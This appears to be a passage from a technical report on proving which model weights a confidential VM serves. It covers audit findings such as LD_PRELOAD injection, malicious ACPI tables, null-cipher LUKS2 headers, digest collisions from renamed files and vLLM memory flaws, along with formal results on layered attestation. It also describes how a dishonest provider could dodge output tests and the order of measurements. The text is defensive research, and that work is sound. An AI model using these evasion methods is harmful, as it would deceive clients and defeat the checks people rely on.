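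Some systems deliberately let applications write entries. In dstack, a container reaches the guest agent through a socket, a special file that programs use to communicate. zkSecurity's sample compose file gives its container access to this socket. A verifier can read the compose file to see which containers have access, and a cautious provider would give it only to the container that measures the weights.

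According to the Confidential Containers project's *Runtime Attestation* page, a workload can ask for arbitrary data to be measured only if a setting on the kernel command line and the attestation agent's own configuration both allow it. The boot chain normally measures the command line, so a verifier can check whether applications had this ability.

Unneeded administrative tools can also become extra writers. zkSecurity found that dstack's production image contained QEMU's guest agent, a program that lets the host run commands inside a VM. A malicious host that managed to start it could have taken over the VM completely. Attaching the necessary device at launch would have changed the measurements, and the VM's configuration prevented attaching one later. The auditors considered that barrier fragile, and Phala removed the program.

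### What tests of the model's replies can add

These defences all concern the agent and the register. A client can also test the weights in use more directly by sending prompts and comparing the replies with those from a trusted copy of the model.

The replies come from the model that answered the prompt, but even a fresh hash might be computed from other weights. The client could send a random number and ask the VM to hash it together with the weights, and an agent that had only memorised the old digest couldn't answer correctly. But the provider could keep the genuine file on disk to answer such requests and load another model onto the GPU.

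These audits can be wrong. The 2026 audit flagged 78% of base-model changes and 8% of honest temperature changes, so a single test would miss about one substitution in five. Suppose a client runs three such audits and raises an alarm if at least two flag a change. If the audits' errors were independent, the client would catch 88% of substitutions and raise false alarms for 1.8% of temperature changes. Repeating real audits would help less, because two models that respond similarly to one set of prompts will probably respond similarly to the next.

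A client needs many more prompts to detect a small difference between models. The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B that Schnabl and colleagues tested scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version. A client would need about 480 questions to tell those two scores apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction. If the provider sent only one request in twenty to the 4-bit copy, the average score would fall by less than 0.4 percentage points, and the client would need roughly 190,000 questions, which is more than MMLU contains. Tests that compare the wording or probabilities of individual replies can be more sensitive than a benchmark score, but they also need more prompts when only a fraction of requests go to the other copy.

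Planted behaviour is even harder to find. An attacker can fine-tune a model to recommend a certain bank only when a rare phrase appears in the prompt. On other inputs the altered model may answer much like the original, and a client that doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to include it in a test. A digest would reveal the change if an honest agent computed it from the bytes the server loaded.

A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the tests. If the prompts come from a public benchmark, the server can send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheaper one. Test prompts should therefore resemble the client's normal traffic and be mixed in with it.

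Attested settings make output tests more useful. A client that knows the temperature, system prompt and numerical precision from the measured configuration can run its own trusted copy of the model with the same settings, so it won't mistake a legitimate temperature change for a substituted model. If the replies still clearly differ, the client has reason to doubt the reported digest or the settings, even though every register matches.

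For proprietary weights, the client has no trusted copy to run. It can compare new replies with ones it saved earlier, which may reveal a change of model. If the provider loaded the substitute from the first day, this comparison won't reveal it.

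## Inputs that change the agent without changing its measurement

A measuring agent can have the correct digest and still misbehave, because the digest covers only the agent's file. The agent's behavior also depends on everything it reads as it runs, including environment variables, hardware descriptions, disk headers and clients' requests.

WhatsApp provides the most detailed public example. Before launching Private Processing, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to review it. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the review in February 2025, with full access to the source code and deployed machines. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta insider. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain et al., 2025) describes 28 findings, including eight high-severity ones. Several of the flaws would have let an insider change what the VM did without changing its launch measurement.

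### Settings that the host supplies after measurement

Each VM needs some information that differs between machines, such as network addresses and certificates. Meta's host supplied this information on a disk image, and a startup script copied files from the image into the VM. The launch measurement didn't cover the image, and the script didn't validate its contents. One file set a helper service's environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts.

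On Linux, the variable `LD_PRELOAD` names a library that a program must load before its other libraries, so anyone who can set it can run code inside the program. In finding TOB-WAPI-13, Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer with access to the host could have exploited this:

1. The engineer builds a false disk image. It contains a malicious library named `evil.json` and an environment file that sets `LD_PRELOAD` to the library's path.
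2. The startup script copies both files into the VM. It accepts the library because it copies every file in one folder whose name ends in `.json`.
3. The helper service starts and loads the library with root privileges.
4. The library replaces the main service with a copy that leaks users' data through the logs.

The boot chain has passed its checks by step 2, so a client sees the expected launch measurement. The VMs that ran the language models had the same weakness. A library loaded this way could also replace a measuring agent's hash function, as in the pickle example.

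Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables. Each value can have at most 50 characters, all of which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. A value therefore can't contain a slash, which a full file path needs.

The restriction on names matters more than the restriction on values, because a harmless-looking value can be dangerous. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a security check in the inference server vLLM that used Python's `assert` statement. Python skips these statements if the variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE` is set to 1, and without the check a malicious model could run code on the server. The value `1` would pass Meta's character filter, so only the list of permitted names could block this setting.

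### Hardware descriptions that contain code

An operating system learns what hardware it has from ACPI tables. In a VM, the hypervisor supplies these tables. Some contain small programs, which the kernel runs while it sets up devices.

Meta's launch measurement left out the tables because they weren't part of the VM's initial memory. For finding TOB-WAPI-17, Hess and colleagues wrote a table describing a nonexistent device with a setup program that would write the value `DEADBEEF` to a chosen address in the VM's memory. They gave the table to QEMU through a standard option, started the VM, and found the value at that address.

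The host can't write directly to a confidential VM's protected memory, but in this attack the VM's own kernel writes to it instead. An attacker could use the same method to alter the kernel or a running agent.

A character filter can't make such a table safe, because the table contains a program. Meta instead switched to firmware, based on Oak's stage0, that compares the table it receives from QEMU with an expected digest. The launch measurement now covers that digest. Meta also keeps the table itself and the QEMU command that generated it. Hess and colleagues recommended publishing both, since outsiders can't tell from a digest what a table does.

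### Model files and their names

Meta's language-model servers originally loaded weights from pickle files, which can run code as they load (finding TOB-WAPI-15). Meta already recorded the files' digests in a public log, but an engineer could still have hidden code in a weight file that would take over the server, and logged the file's correct digest. Only reviewers who had signed a confidentiality agreement could inspect the files, and hidden code is harder to find in a model file than in source code.

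In the short term, the auditors suggested using PyTorch's `weights_only` option, which restricts what a pickle file can do, but the option has had serious flaws. In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, attackers could run commands even with it turned on, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in an open vulnerability database. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions before 2.10.0, that could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code.

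Meta moved to vLLM, so its production servers no longer run the old loading code. Hess and colleagues write that vLLM doesn't support pickle files, but according to vLLM's documentation, the default loading mode falls back to PyTorch's older, pickle-based format if it finds no safetensors files. An operator should therefore select safetensors explicitly and measure that setting.

Meta has not fixed a related weakness, TOB-WAPI-19. To compute a folder's digest, its system hashes each file, arranges the digests in alphabetical order of file name, and hashes the result. The names themselves don't affect the digest, so these two folders have the same one:

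| Contents | Name in the published folder | Name in the altered folder |
|---|---|---|
| LONG PROMPT | `summarize_long_conversations.json` | `ignored.json` |
| SHORT PROMPT | `summarize_short_conversations.json` | `summarize_long_conversations.json` |

In both cases the digest is

SHA-256(SHA-256(LONG PROMPT) || SHA-256(SHORT PROMPT))

With the altered folder, the service would use the short prompt for long conversations. An engineer could also publish a malicious file under a name that no program reads, then rename it so that the server loads it as model weights.

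Meta replied that these artifacts can't run unmeasured code, and that code review and access controls make the attack harder. The first point addresses the auditors' main scenario, in which the renamed file was a malicious pickle. It doesn't rule out swapping one prompt or set of weights for another, which requires no code. The auditors recommended packing each folder into a single archive and hashing it, so that the digest also covers the file names.

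### Disks with an altered encryption header

Many confidential VMs use LUKS2, a common Linux format for disk encryption, to keep data on the host's disk between restarts. A LUKS2 disk starts with a header that the host can read and edit. The header names the ciphers in use and contains the key to the data, encrypted with a passphrase.

Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes an attack that affected eight systems. Cryptsetup, the Linux tool that opens LUKS2 disks, accepted a "null" cipher that leaves data unchanged. The attack works as follows:

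1. The host prepares a disk whose header names the null cipher for both the key and the data.
2. The VM tries to open the disk with its secret passphrase. The null cipher ignores the passphrase, so any passphrase works.
3. Cryptsetup reports success, and the VM treats the disk as encrypted.
4. The VM reads settings that the host wrote, and writes its secrets to the disk unencrypted.

According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, Edgeless Systems' Constellation treated a disk as confidential if it opened successfully. If an enforcing agent kept its list of expected digests on such a disk, the host could write its own list. The launch measurement wouldn't change, because the VM would still be running its original code.

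Cryptsetup's maintainers said that LUKS wasn't meant to provide integrity in this setting and that older disks needed null ciphers. Since version 2.8.1, cryptsetup has refused a null cipher for the key if the passphrase isn't empty. This blocks the attack above but not a variant in which a host that has a genuine header leaves the encrypted key unchanged and sets only the data cipher to null. The VM then unlocks the key with its passphrase, but the null cipher never uses the key.

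To prevent both attacks without risking a double read, the VM must first copy the header into protected memory. Trail of Bits lists three ways to check the copy:

- **Authenticate it.** When the VM creates the disk, it computes a tag over the whole header with a secret key, and it checks the tag each time it opens the disk. Flashbots and Fortanix chose this method.
- **Check each field.** The VM accepts only the expected ciphers, a single key entry and no unexpected options. Edgeless Systems, Oasis, dstack, Cosmian and Secret Network did this.
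- **Measure it.** The VM records the header, without its random parts, where a remote verifier can check it.

Trail of Bits prefers the first method because any change to the header invalidates the tag. Checking fields works with existing disks, but developers have to anticipate every dangerous setting. The affected feature of the eighth system, Confidential Containers, was not yet in production.

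Trail of Bits had no sign that anyone had used the attack. Even after the fix, a malicious operator could start an old image and exploit the flaw if clients still accept the measurements of older versions. Trail of Bits therefore advised verifiers to reject versions from before the fix.

### Requests that take over a running server

An attacker can also break into a VM through the ordinary prompt interface. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* (2026) describes such a flaw in vLLM versions 0.10.2 and 0.11.0. Clients can send these versions a prompt as embeddings, the numbers a model uses to represent text. The embeddings may be in a sparse format, which lists only the nonzero numbers and their positions.

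The server expands this list into a full array by writing each number at its stated position. Suppose the array has ten places and a malicious request assigns a number to position 5,000. If the server doesn't check the position, it writes that number into memory outside the array. PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off this check by default, and vLLM didn't turn it back on. An attacker could therefore crash the server and might be able to run code in it. vLLM 0.11.1 fixed the flaw.

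Suppose an attacker uses such a flaw to run code in the server on a TDX machine. As with any break-in after launch, the launch measurement and the registers stay the same, because no program measures clients' requests. IMA and dm-verity don't detect the attack either, because the attacker's code exists only in the server's memory and the files on disk are still genuine.

The server controls the model in GPU memory, so an attacker who can run code inside the server could overwrite the weights in that memory without tampering with the measuring agent.

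Linux makes such attacks harder by placing a program's data at random addresses, but other bugs can reveal those addresses. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how vLLM replied to an invalid image with an error message that contained a memory address. The message reduced the number of likely memory layouts from four billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with a flaw in an image decoder to run code on the server. vLLM fixed the leak in version 0.14.1.

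Model files can exploit parsers in similar ways. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a bug in the model-file parser of llama.cpp, another program for running language models. A malicious file could make the parser reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes past the end of that memory. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file but missed some cases. CERT/CC's *VU#915947* (2026) describes a flaw in the inference server SGLang, which processed chat templates without a sandbox, so a template in a model file could run code.

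If the agent hashes a malicious model file before any program parses it, the file's digest stays in the register as evidence, but a malicious request leaves no such evidence. Even if the agent hashed every request, a verifier would have no reference values to compare the hashes with, because requests aren't known in advance.

The AI provider can exploit these flaws too. It could build its image with vLLM 0.11.0, publish correct reference values, and later send a malicious request as if it were an ordinary client. A reviewer who rebuilt the image would get the right digest and might not notice the flaw. So a client or its auditor needs to know which software versions the image contains and reject any with known flaws.

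### Changes to containers after launch

Administrators can also change a confidential VM without exploiting a bug. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes VMs that run containers for several customers under Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. After boot, an administrator can start new containers, loosen network rules or change security settings. Kubernetes can add a helper container to a customer's application without the customer knowing. The launch measurement shows none of these changes.

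Their system records changes from inside the VM. Before the root filesystem mounts, a program in the initrd checks the filesystem and the initial policy against hashes on the measured kernel command line. Three other components then work together:

- The enforcer applies approved changes and controls access to protected files. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.
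- The recorder hashes container images, configuration files and policies, and logs the enforcer's actions.
- The reporter signs the relevant records with a key that it creates at startup. AMD's attestation report covers the public half of this key, so a verifier can tie the signature to the VM.

Galanou and colleagues tested a prototype on AMD SEV-SNP. Checking a root filesystem of about 2.6 GB added 2.63 seconds to startup. The eBPF access checks caused no measurable slowdown when programs opened files. A report on one application took about 12 milliseconds, including hashing 12 files totaling 92 KB.

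When the researchers used IMA to record every file access while compiling the Linux kernel, a single build took about 5% longer, and 64 simultaneous builds took up to 62% longer. A small eBPF program that recorded only the source of the code added negligible delay. An AI server opens far fewer files than a compiler, so IMA would probably slow it less, but the researchers did not test machine-learning workloads.

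The 12-millisecond figure doesn't apply to large models, because hashing a 140 GB weight file for each report would take minutes. A model server would have to reuse the digest it computed when loading the weights, or rely on dm-verity.

This system can detect a replaced container or an edited policy, but an attacker who controls the VM's kernel can switch off the eBPF programs. The vLLM attack could also go unrecorded, because injected code can change the weights in GPU memory without opening a file or starting a program. The records are in files instead of a hardware register, so an attacker who took over the recorder could delete earlier entries.

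### How far the rule on unmeasured inputs can go

In April 2026, Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* concluded that developers should measure each input to a confidential VM during boot, or else assume that an attacker may have written it.

The rule holds because the measurements in a report identify only the code and the measured inputs. The client has no information about the unmeasured inputs, so it can rely on the agent only if the agent behaves correctly whatever they contain. In TOB-WAPI-13, the service worked correctly with almost any environment file, but one line in that file was enough to give an attacker control.

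Measuring works well for inputs that the provider can fix in advance, such as prompts, server settings and ACPI tables. It works badly for network addresses and certificates, because they would give each machine a different measurement and verifiers would need a reference value for every machine. An input can also be unsafe even when it is measured, as with the pickle files.

Treating an input as hostile works best when a short list can describe all the safe values, as it can for Meta's environment variables and the fields of a LUKS2 header. Images, embeddings and model files are much harder to check safely, because the checking code is complicated and may contain bugs.

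The kernel can't avoid hostile input, because it constantly handles data from virtual disks, network cards and other devices that the host controls. Hess and colleagues also found that Meta's VMs exposed unnecessary hardware ports to the host. Meta's kernel now allows access only to ports on a fixed list.

If the VM can neither measure nor fully check an input, the designer can still limit the damage from a successful attack. For example, a separate process could decode images and pass only an array of pixels to the inference server. An attacker who exploited the decoder would then control a process with no access to the GPU or the measurement registers. The server would still need to check the size of the array. This approach can't fully protect the server, which has to handle requests from clients as well as the model.

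### Comparing the remedies

No single precaution covers all these attacks:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller image | Attacks through unneeded drivers and tools | Attacks on software the service needs |
| Input validation | Dangerous settings and malformed headers | Attacks that exploit bugs in the validation code |
| No shell or remote login | Changes by an administrator who logs in to the VM | Malicious files from the host and malicious requests |
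| Agent that exits before the server starts | Later attacks on the agent | Attacks on the server and its weights |
| Regular restarts | Intrusions that persist in memory | A repeat of the same attack |

Developers who want to make an image smaller first have to find what it doesn't need. Hess and colleagues recommend smatch, a tool that searches the kernel's source code for places that read data from the host. In their example, it drew attention to a driver for a network switch that Meta's VMs had no apparent reason to use. Removing such a driver adds no run-time overhead. An inference server is harder to reduce, because features such as image input are part of the service.

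Blocking remote login would not stop the attack described in TOB-WAPI-13, because the engineer needs access only to the host and the VM loads the malicious library by itself. It is still useful against an administrator who would otherwise edit files in the running VM.

Clients can't attack an agent that measures the weights and exits before the first request arrives. But some program has to stay running to request new attestation reports, as Meta's attestation agent does for each connection. One solution is to have a short-lived program measure the weights into a register and a smaller program stay running to fetch reports. This works on TDX, but plain SEV-SNP has no run-time register to preserve the first program's result.

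Restarts limit how long an intrusion lasts. If attackers break in at random times, weekly restarts leave an intruder in the VM for three and a half days on average, and daily restarts for twelve hours. Reloading a 140 GB model through dm-verity takes about a minute, or less than 0.1% of a day. But an attacker with a working exploit can use it again as soon as the VM restarts, so restarts help most when they also install a fix. Each restart needs to create a fresh VM from the measured image, because restarting only the server would leave a compromised kernel in place.

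Whichever remedies a provider chooses, it should test them with bad inputs. Trail of Bits concluded that such tests could have caught many of the problems in Meta's system. In finding TOB-WAPI-23, for example, a startup service checked the model weights and prompts against their transparency proofs. When the auditors altered one of these artifacts, the check failed as it should, but the main server started anyway. The developers had specified that the check should run first, but the finished image didn't require it to succeed before the server started. Meta corrected this, and in a repeat test the server did not start.

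## What has been proved about measuring lower layers first

The boot-chain argument works only if each stage stays uncorrupted from its own measurement until it measures the next stage. But an attacker can corrupt a component after it has been measured, for example with a malicious request to vLLM. In *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* (2016), Paul Rowe allowed for corruption at any time and proved what an attacker must do to escape detection. Datta, Franklin and colleagues had earlier given a way to prove properties of such systems in *A Logic of Secure Systems and its Application to Trusted Computing*. According to Rowe, their logic covers only static corruption, so it can't describe an attacker who corrupts a component partway through and repairs it afterwards.

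### Rowe's model

A system in the model is a set of components, one of which is the root of trust. The "measures" relation lists which components can measure which others, and the "context" relation lists which components each one depends on for a clean run-time environment. In Rowe's main example, a network gateway requests a fresh virus scan from a computer before letting it connect. A corrupted kernel could hide an infected folder from even an uncorrupted virus checker, so the kernel belongs to the checker's context.

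Every component must trace its measurements back to the root, and no component may depend on itself, even indirectly.

Three kinds of event can then happen: one component measures another, the attacker corrupts a component, or the attacker repairs one so that it passes a later check. The attacker can corrupt or repair any component except the root at any time. Rowe claims only that measurements are meaningless if the root is corrupt, not that the root is unbreakable.

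The model includes a strong assumption that a measurement always reveals whether the target is corrupt when the measurer and its whole context are sound. Under the same assumption, the target always looks uncorrupted if the measurer or any part of its context is corrupt.

A confidential VM that measures model weights fits this model with five components:

| Component | Measurer | Context it runs in |
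|---|---|---|
| Root of trust (the processor) | None | None |
| Firmware | Root of trust | None |
| Kernel | Firmware | None |
| Agent | Kernel, for example through IMA | Kernel |
| Weights | Agent | None |

"Corrupt" weights are simply weights that differ from the ones the verifier expects. For any target *t*, Rowe defines two sets:

D1(*t*) = the measurers of *t*, together with their context

D2(*t*) = D1 of every member of D1(*t*)

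For the weights, this gives

D1(weights) = {agent, kernel}

D2(weights) = D1(agent) ∪ D1(kernel) = {kernel} ∪ {firmware} = {kernel, firmware}

The verifier can trust the measurement only if every member of D1 is sound, so the agent and the kernel must both be sound when the agent hashes the weights. The firmware isn't in D1 because it has finished its work by then, and it matters only because it measured the kernel.

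### The "recent or deep" theorem

Rowe calls a measurement well supported if the root made it, or if every member of D1 for its target was measured earlier. The weight measurement is therefore well supported if the agent and the kernel were both measured first.

The theorem concerns a well-supported measurement of *t* by some component other than the root. If *t* is corrupt at that moment, and no measurement in the whole run shows any corruption, then at least one of these must be true:

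1. **Recent corruption.** The attacker corrupted a member of D1(*t*) after that member's own measurement and before the measurement of *t*.
2. **Deep corruption.** The attacker corrupted a member of D2(*t*) at some time before the measurement of *t*.

For the weights, a recent corruption means corrupting the agent or the kernel between two measurements. A deep corruption means corrupting the kernel or the firmware at any earlier time.

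To prove this, suppose altered weights passed the check. By the accuracy assumption, either the agent or the kernel was corrupt when the agent hashed the weights. The corrupt component had itself passed an earlier measurement. If it was sound at that time, the attacker must have corrupted it afterwards, which is a recent corruption. If it was already corrupt, its measurer or that measurer's context must have been corrupt too. Those components belong to D2, so this is a deep corruption.

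If the system measured every layer from the bottom up, the same reasoning applies again to the deep case. This repetition must end, because the attacker can't corrupt the root. Every undetected attack on such a system therefore includes corrupting at least one component after that component was measured, so altering files in advance isn't enough.

### Measuring the agent before or after the weights

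The two runs below use the same components and produce the same digests, all of which match their reference values. The attacker has already replaced the weights in both runs, and in the second has also replaced the agent.

| Step | Agent's measurement comes first | Agent's measurement comes last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The root measures the firmware, which measures the kernel | The root measures the firmware, which measures the kernel |
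| 2 | The kernel measures the genuine agent | The false agent reports the expected weight digest |
| 3 | The attacker corrupts the running agent | The attacker restores the genuine agent |
| 4 | The corrupted agent reports the expected weight digest | The kernel measures the genuine agent |

In the first run, the attacker has to break into the agent between steps 2 and 4, corrupt the kernel in time, or have corrupted something deeper.

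In the second run, the attacker can spend months preparing the false agent and only has to put the genuine one back before step 4. If the agent's file is on an unprotected disk, a hostile host can do this by returning the false file when the agent starts and the genuine file when the kernel hashes it. The theorem doesn't apply, because the weight measurement was not well supported.

Helble, Kretz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Flexible Mechanisms for Remote Attestation* that this difference matters because repairing a component in a short time is easier than corrupting one. They also advise against taking the two measurements at the same time, since an attacker may be able to delay one and get the order that suits them.

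Software can search for such attacks. Rowe, Ramsdell and Kretz (2021), in *Automated Trust Analysis of Copland Specifications for Layered Attestations*, used a program called Chase, which lists every run that fits a set of assumptions. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues, in *Layered Attestation of a Cross Domain System*, applied Chase to a chain much like the one above, in which one tool measures the kernel, IMA measures the agent, and the agent measures an application. They assumed that the attacker couldn't corrupt IMA or the tool that measures the kernel. Chase found three ways to hide a corrupted application:

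- Corrupt the agent after its measurement.
- Corrupt the kernel after its measurement.
- Corrupt both, and use the kernel to hide the corrupted agent from IMA.

In a similar example from the tutorial *Semantics, languages and tools for layered attestation*, Chase found no successful attack once the assumptions ruled out corrupted hypervisor components and any corruption during the attestation.

### How long "recent" can last

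In the theorem, "recent" means "since the component's own measurement", however long ago that was. Rowe expects the verifier to keep this period short. The verifier starts the attestation by choosing a random number, the system then takes its higher-level measurements, and the verifier rejects any answer that takes too long. This leaves an attacker only seconds or minutes to corrupt the agent after its measurement.

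A typical AI server's boot chain instead measures the agent once, and the VM may then run for weeks. If the provider loads a new adapter on day 20, any corruption of the agent during those 20 days counts as recent. The client's random number proves that the report is new, but the agent's digest inside it dates from day 0. A provider can avoid this long window by starting a new VM for each new artifact, as Meta does for new versions of its containers.

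If the agent hashes the weights during startup, the window lasts only minutes and the theorem gives a much stronger guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the state of the weights when the agent hashed them. It doesn't rule out a double read, so the VM still needs dm-verity or a protected copy.

The formal model also treats a measurement as instantaneous, but hashing a large weight file can take minutes, and the agent and kernel have to remain uncompromised throughout.

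### Showing the order of measurements in the evidence

A remote verifier can't observe the measurements directly, so it has to work out their order from the evidence. Rowe's theorem doesn't help a verifier that can't tell the two runs in the table apart. Rowe's companion paper, *Bundling Evidence for Layered Attestation*, examines three ways of using a TPM to record the order.

The simplest approach is for all components to extend one shared register. The register preserves the order of its entries but not which component wrote each one. In the virus-scan example, a corrupted virus checker can therefore write all five expected digests in the right order, without the components that should have checked it taking part. This attack requires neither a recent corruption nor the corruption of any deeper component.

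Giving each component a register that only it can extend prevents this impersonation, but it loses the order of entries made by different components. The final values don't show whether the kernel recorded the agent before or after the agent recorded the weights.

Rowe's solution keeps the separate registers and links them with signed quotes. For the weights, it would work like this:

1. The kernel measures the agent and records the digest in the kernel's register.
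2. The TPM signs a quote, Q1, containing that register's value and the verifier's random number.
3. The agent extends its own register with Q1.
4. The agent hashes the weights and extends its register with their digest.
5. The TPM signs a second quote, Q2, over the agent's register.

The two quotes then have this structure:

Q1 = Sign(random number, kernel's register: digest of agent)

Q2 = Sign(random number, agent's register: Q1, digest of weights)

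Only the TPM can produce its signature, so nobody could have obtained Q1 before the kernel's entry existed. Because Q1 comes before the weight digest in the agent's register, the kernel must have recorded the agent's digest before the weight digest was recorded.

Even this shows only the order in which the components recorded their results. Rowe's *Principles of Layered Attestation* (2016), a combined version of the two papers, illustrates how every component could take its measurement early and then wait for the quote from the layer below before recording it. The companion paper therefore also assumes that sound components record only their latest measurement of a target, and that they take that measurement after recording the lower layer's quote.

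With these assumptions, Rowe proves that if the nested quotes show no corruption, then either the measurements really happened from the bottom up, or the attacker made a recent or deep corruption. An attacker who fakes the order without being detected must therefore still carry out one of these two difficult kinds of corruption.

The method is difficult to use on current confidential VMs because it needs a register for each measuring component, with strict control over who can extend it. Neither TDX under ordinary Linux permissions nor plain SEV-SNP offers that. Rowe was thinking of virtual TPMs, which could offer more registers and finer access rules than a physical chip.

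One shared register is enough during an ordinary measured boot because a corrupted stage can't erase its own digest. This works as long as measured code makes the first entry and each stage stays uncorrupted until it has recorded the next. Thomas and colleagues argue that the second condition holds on their computer because its boot code takes no outside input. That condition is harder to guarantee in a confidential VM, where the host supplies some of the boot's inputs.

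If the VM handles those inputs safely, one register can also cover the weights. The agent must hash the weights during startup and close the register with a separator before any program accepts requests.

The evidence can also change after a correct measurement, if it passes through another program before it is signed. *Evidence Tampering and Chain of Custody in Layered Attestations* (2024) defines which components have an opportunity to alter each result before it reaches the verifier. The verifier knows in advance how the evidence should be arranged, so an attacker can change only the measured values. The paper gives methods for finding every such opportunity and a procedure for rewriting an attestation to leave as few as possible. Its results were checked with the proof assistant Coq. An agent that extends a hardware register directly gives other programs little chance to interfere. If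 the agent instead passes the weight digest to a separate program that requests the attestation report, that program could replace the digest.

### Five maxims for a working system

Thomas and colleagues tried to apply these ideas to ordinary Linux. Their main example is the computer described earlier that filters email between two networks. They summarize their design in five maxims, and the right-hand column shows how each applies to a VM that measures model weights.

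| Maxim | Application to a model server |
|---|---|
| 1. Restrict how programs interact, so that the result depends on a few parts that are possible to measure | Only the agent can write to the register and the weights folder |
| 2. Re-measure long-running services that take untrusted input, or use short-lived processes that each handle one input | The agent can exit after startup, but the inference server has to keep running |
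| 3. Don't let attestation depend on secrets that a brief intrusion could reveal | An intruder who copies a long-lived private key from the VM's memory can impersonate the VM later |
| 4. Make each attestation show that genuine attestation software produced it after a good boot | The report covers the boot stages and the agent as well as the weights |
| 5. Avoid circular dependencies, and measure lower layers first | The order is kernel, agent, weights |

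The second maxim is the hardest for an AI service to follow. The email system starts a new process for each message, so a malicious message can't corrupt the process that handles the next one. A model server can't do the same without reloading the weights for every prompt. The alternative is to inspect the server's memory while it runs. Thomas and colleagues describe this as delicate work that depends on the program's source code, and they do it only for the kernel.

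### Re-measuring a running kernel

The kernel can't restart for each input either. Thomas and colleagues check it with the Linux Kernel Integrity Measurer (LKIM), which looks for the lasting changes an intruder must make to stay in control. These include altered kernel code and changed function pointers, such as entries in the table that maps programs' requests to kernel functions. The check doesn't depend on how the intruder got in. When the researchers loaded a hostile kernel module, the next check detected it.

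Each attestation follows the fifth maxim. LKIM checks the kernel first, and then other programs check the SELinux policy and the email system's configuration and program files. The TPM signs the results with a key that it will use only if the boot measurements are correct. Over 100 runs, an attestation took 5.48 seconds on average, including 5.05 seconds for LKIM.

The researchers measured the overhead on a four-core desktop computer with a software TPM. With an attestation every 15 seconds, the email system processed 82,956 messages in ten minutes, 1.3% fewer than the 84,060 it processed without attestation. Creating a process took about 4% longer, and the web server nginx handled about 2% fewer requests per second. They didn't test an inference server.

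For a model server, checking the kernel every 15 seconds would greatly shorten the window for a recent corruption of the kernel. But an attacker could still corrupt the kernel, overwrite the weights in GPU memory and repair the kernel between two checks. LKIM would find a sound kernel from then on, while the server kept using the altered weights. Rehashing the weight file wouldn't reveal the change, because only the copy in GPU memory was altered.

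### Which attackers the design excludes

The attacker in Thomas and colleagues' analysis is strong. They can log in as root, boot an altered system, send malicious messages, and corrupt the running kernel and quickly repair it. But the analysis excludes three kinds of attacker:

- those who alter the hardware or the firmware that starts the boot
- those who can corrupt a component very quickly and time this to coincide with an attestation
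- those who exploit two known weaknesses in the design, namely a circular dependency between LKIM and the kernel, and a secret in memory that gives access to the signing key

The researchers justify the second exclusion by arguing that corrupting a system takes skill and therefore time. That is reasonable for an outsider who still has to find a way in, but less convincing for a dishonest AI provider, which chooses the VM's software and knows when clients request reports. Such a provider could leave a flaw in the kernel it ships and have an exploit ready to run in a fraction of a second. For the same reason, a "deep" corruption may be no harder for a provider than a shallow one. The theorem still holds, but the corruption it requires takes the provider little effort unless somebody else has reviewed the image.

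Thomas and colleagues also checked their design with the automated method that Rowe, Ramsdell and Kretz developed. When the attacker could corrupt anything at any time, the method found successful attacks. With the first two exclusions in place, the only attacks left used the circular dependency. When they ruled those out too, none remained. Relaxing any of the restrictions made a successful attack possible again.

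### A kernel and a tool that measure each other

The circular dependency arises because the kernel's IMA feature checks LKIM's program file, while LKIM checks the kernel. LKIM also runs on that kernel and gets its data from it, through eBPF. In Rowe's notation,

D1(kernel) = {LKIM, kernel}

so the verifier can believe the check of the kernel only if the kernel is already sound. The theorem doesn't cover such a system, because Rowe's model forbids loops. The danger is practical as well. Thomas and colleagues showed that a corrupted kernel can turn IMA off. An attacker could then replace LKIM with a program that always reports a healthy kernel.

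According to Rowe, such loops are surprisingly common in production systems, because few have the hardware isolation needed to avoid them. Older versions of LKIM avoided this loop by running in a separate virtual machine and reading the target's memory through the hypervisor. Thomas and colleagues recommend returning to that approach, but it can't work for a confidential VM, because the hypervisor isn't supposed to be able to read the VM's memory.

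SEV-SNP offers another way to separate them, which Thomas and colleagues describe but have not built. It divides a VM into four privilege levels, numbered from 0, the most privileged, to 3. In their sketch:

- A memory manager at level 0 controls which memory the other parts can reach.
- A virtual TPM or similar program at level 1 holds the signing keys.
- The Linux kernel runs at level 2.
- LKIM runs at level 3, where it can read the kernel's memory but not change it.

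A corrupted kernel can't alter LKIM's findings because it has no access to LKIM's memory, and it can't supply false data because LKIM reads the kernel's memory directly. This design would also protect the signing keys if the kernel were briefly corrupted, as the third maxim requires. The keys would be new at each launch, and AMD's attestation report would tie them to the VM.

### When a sound measurer misses a corrupted program

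All of these proofs assume that a sound measurer detects every corrupted target. Rowe acknowledges that real measurements are imperfect. A harmless edit can change a hash, and a run-time check that covers only some of a program's data can miss a corruption. Rowe leaves the effect of such errors to future work.

The assumption is nearly true for a weight file. It fails more easily for a program, because a program's behavior depends on more than its file. The `LD_PRELOAD` attack that Trail of Bits found in Meta's system would work against a measuring agent even if everything were measured in the right order, because the attack leaves the agent's file unchanged.

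In Rowe's terms, this is either an inaccurate measurement or a recent corruption that the attacker prepared in advance. Either way, the attacker doesn't have to race against the attestation, and measuring lower layers first gives no protection. The kernel's measurement of the agent would have to cover the agent's libraries and settings too.

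## What a verifier must check before believing a weight hash

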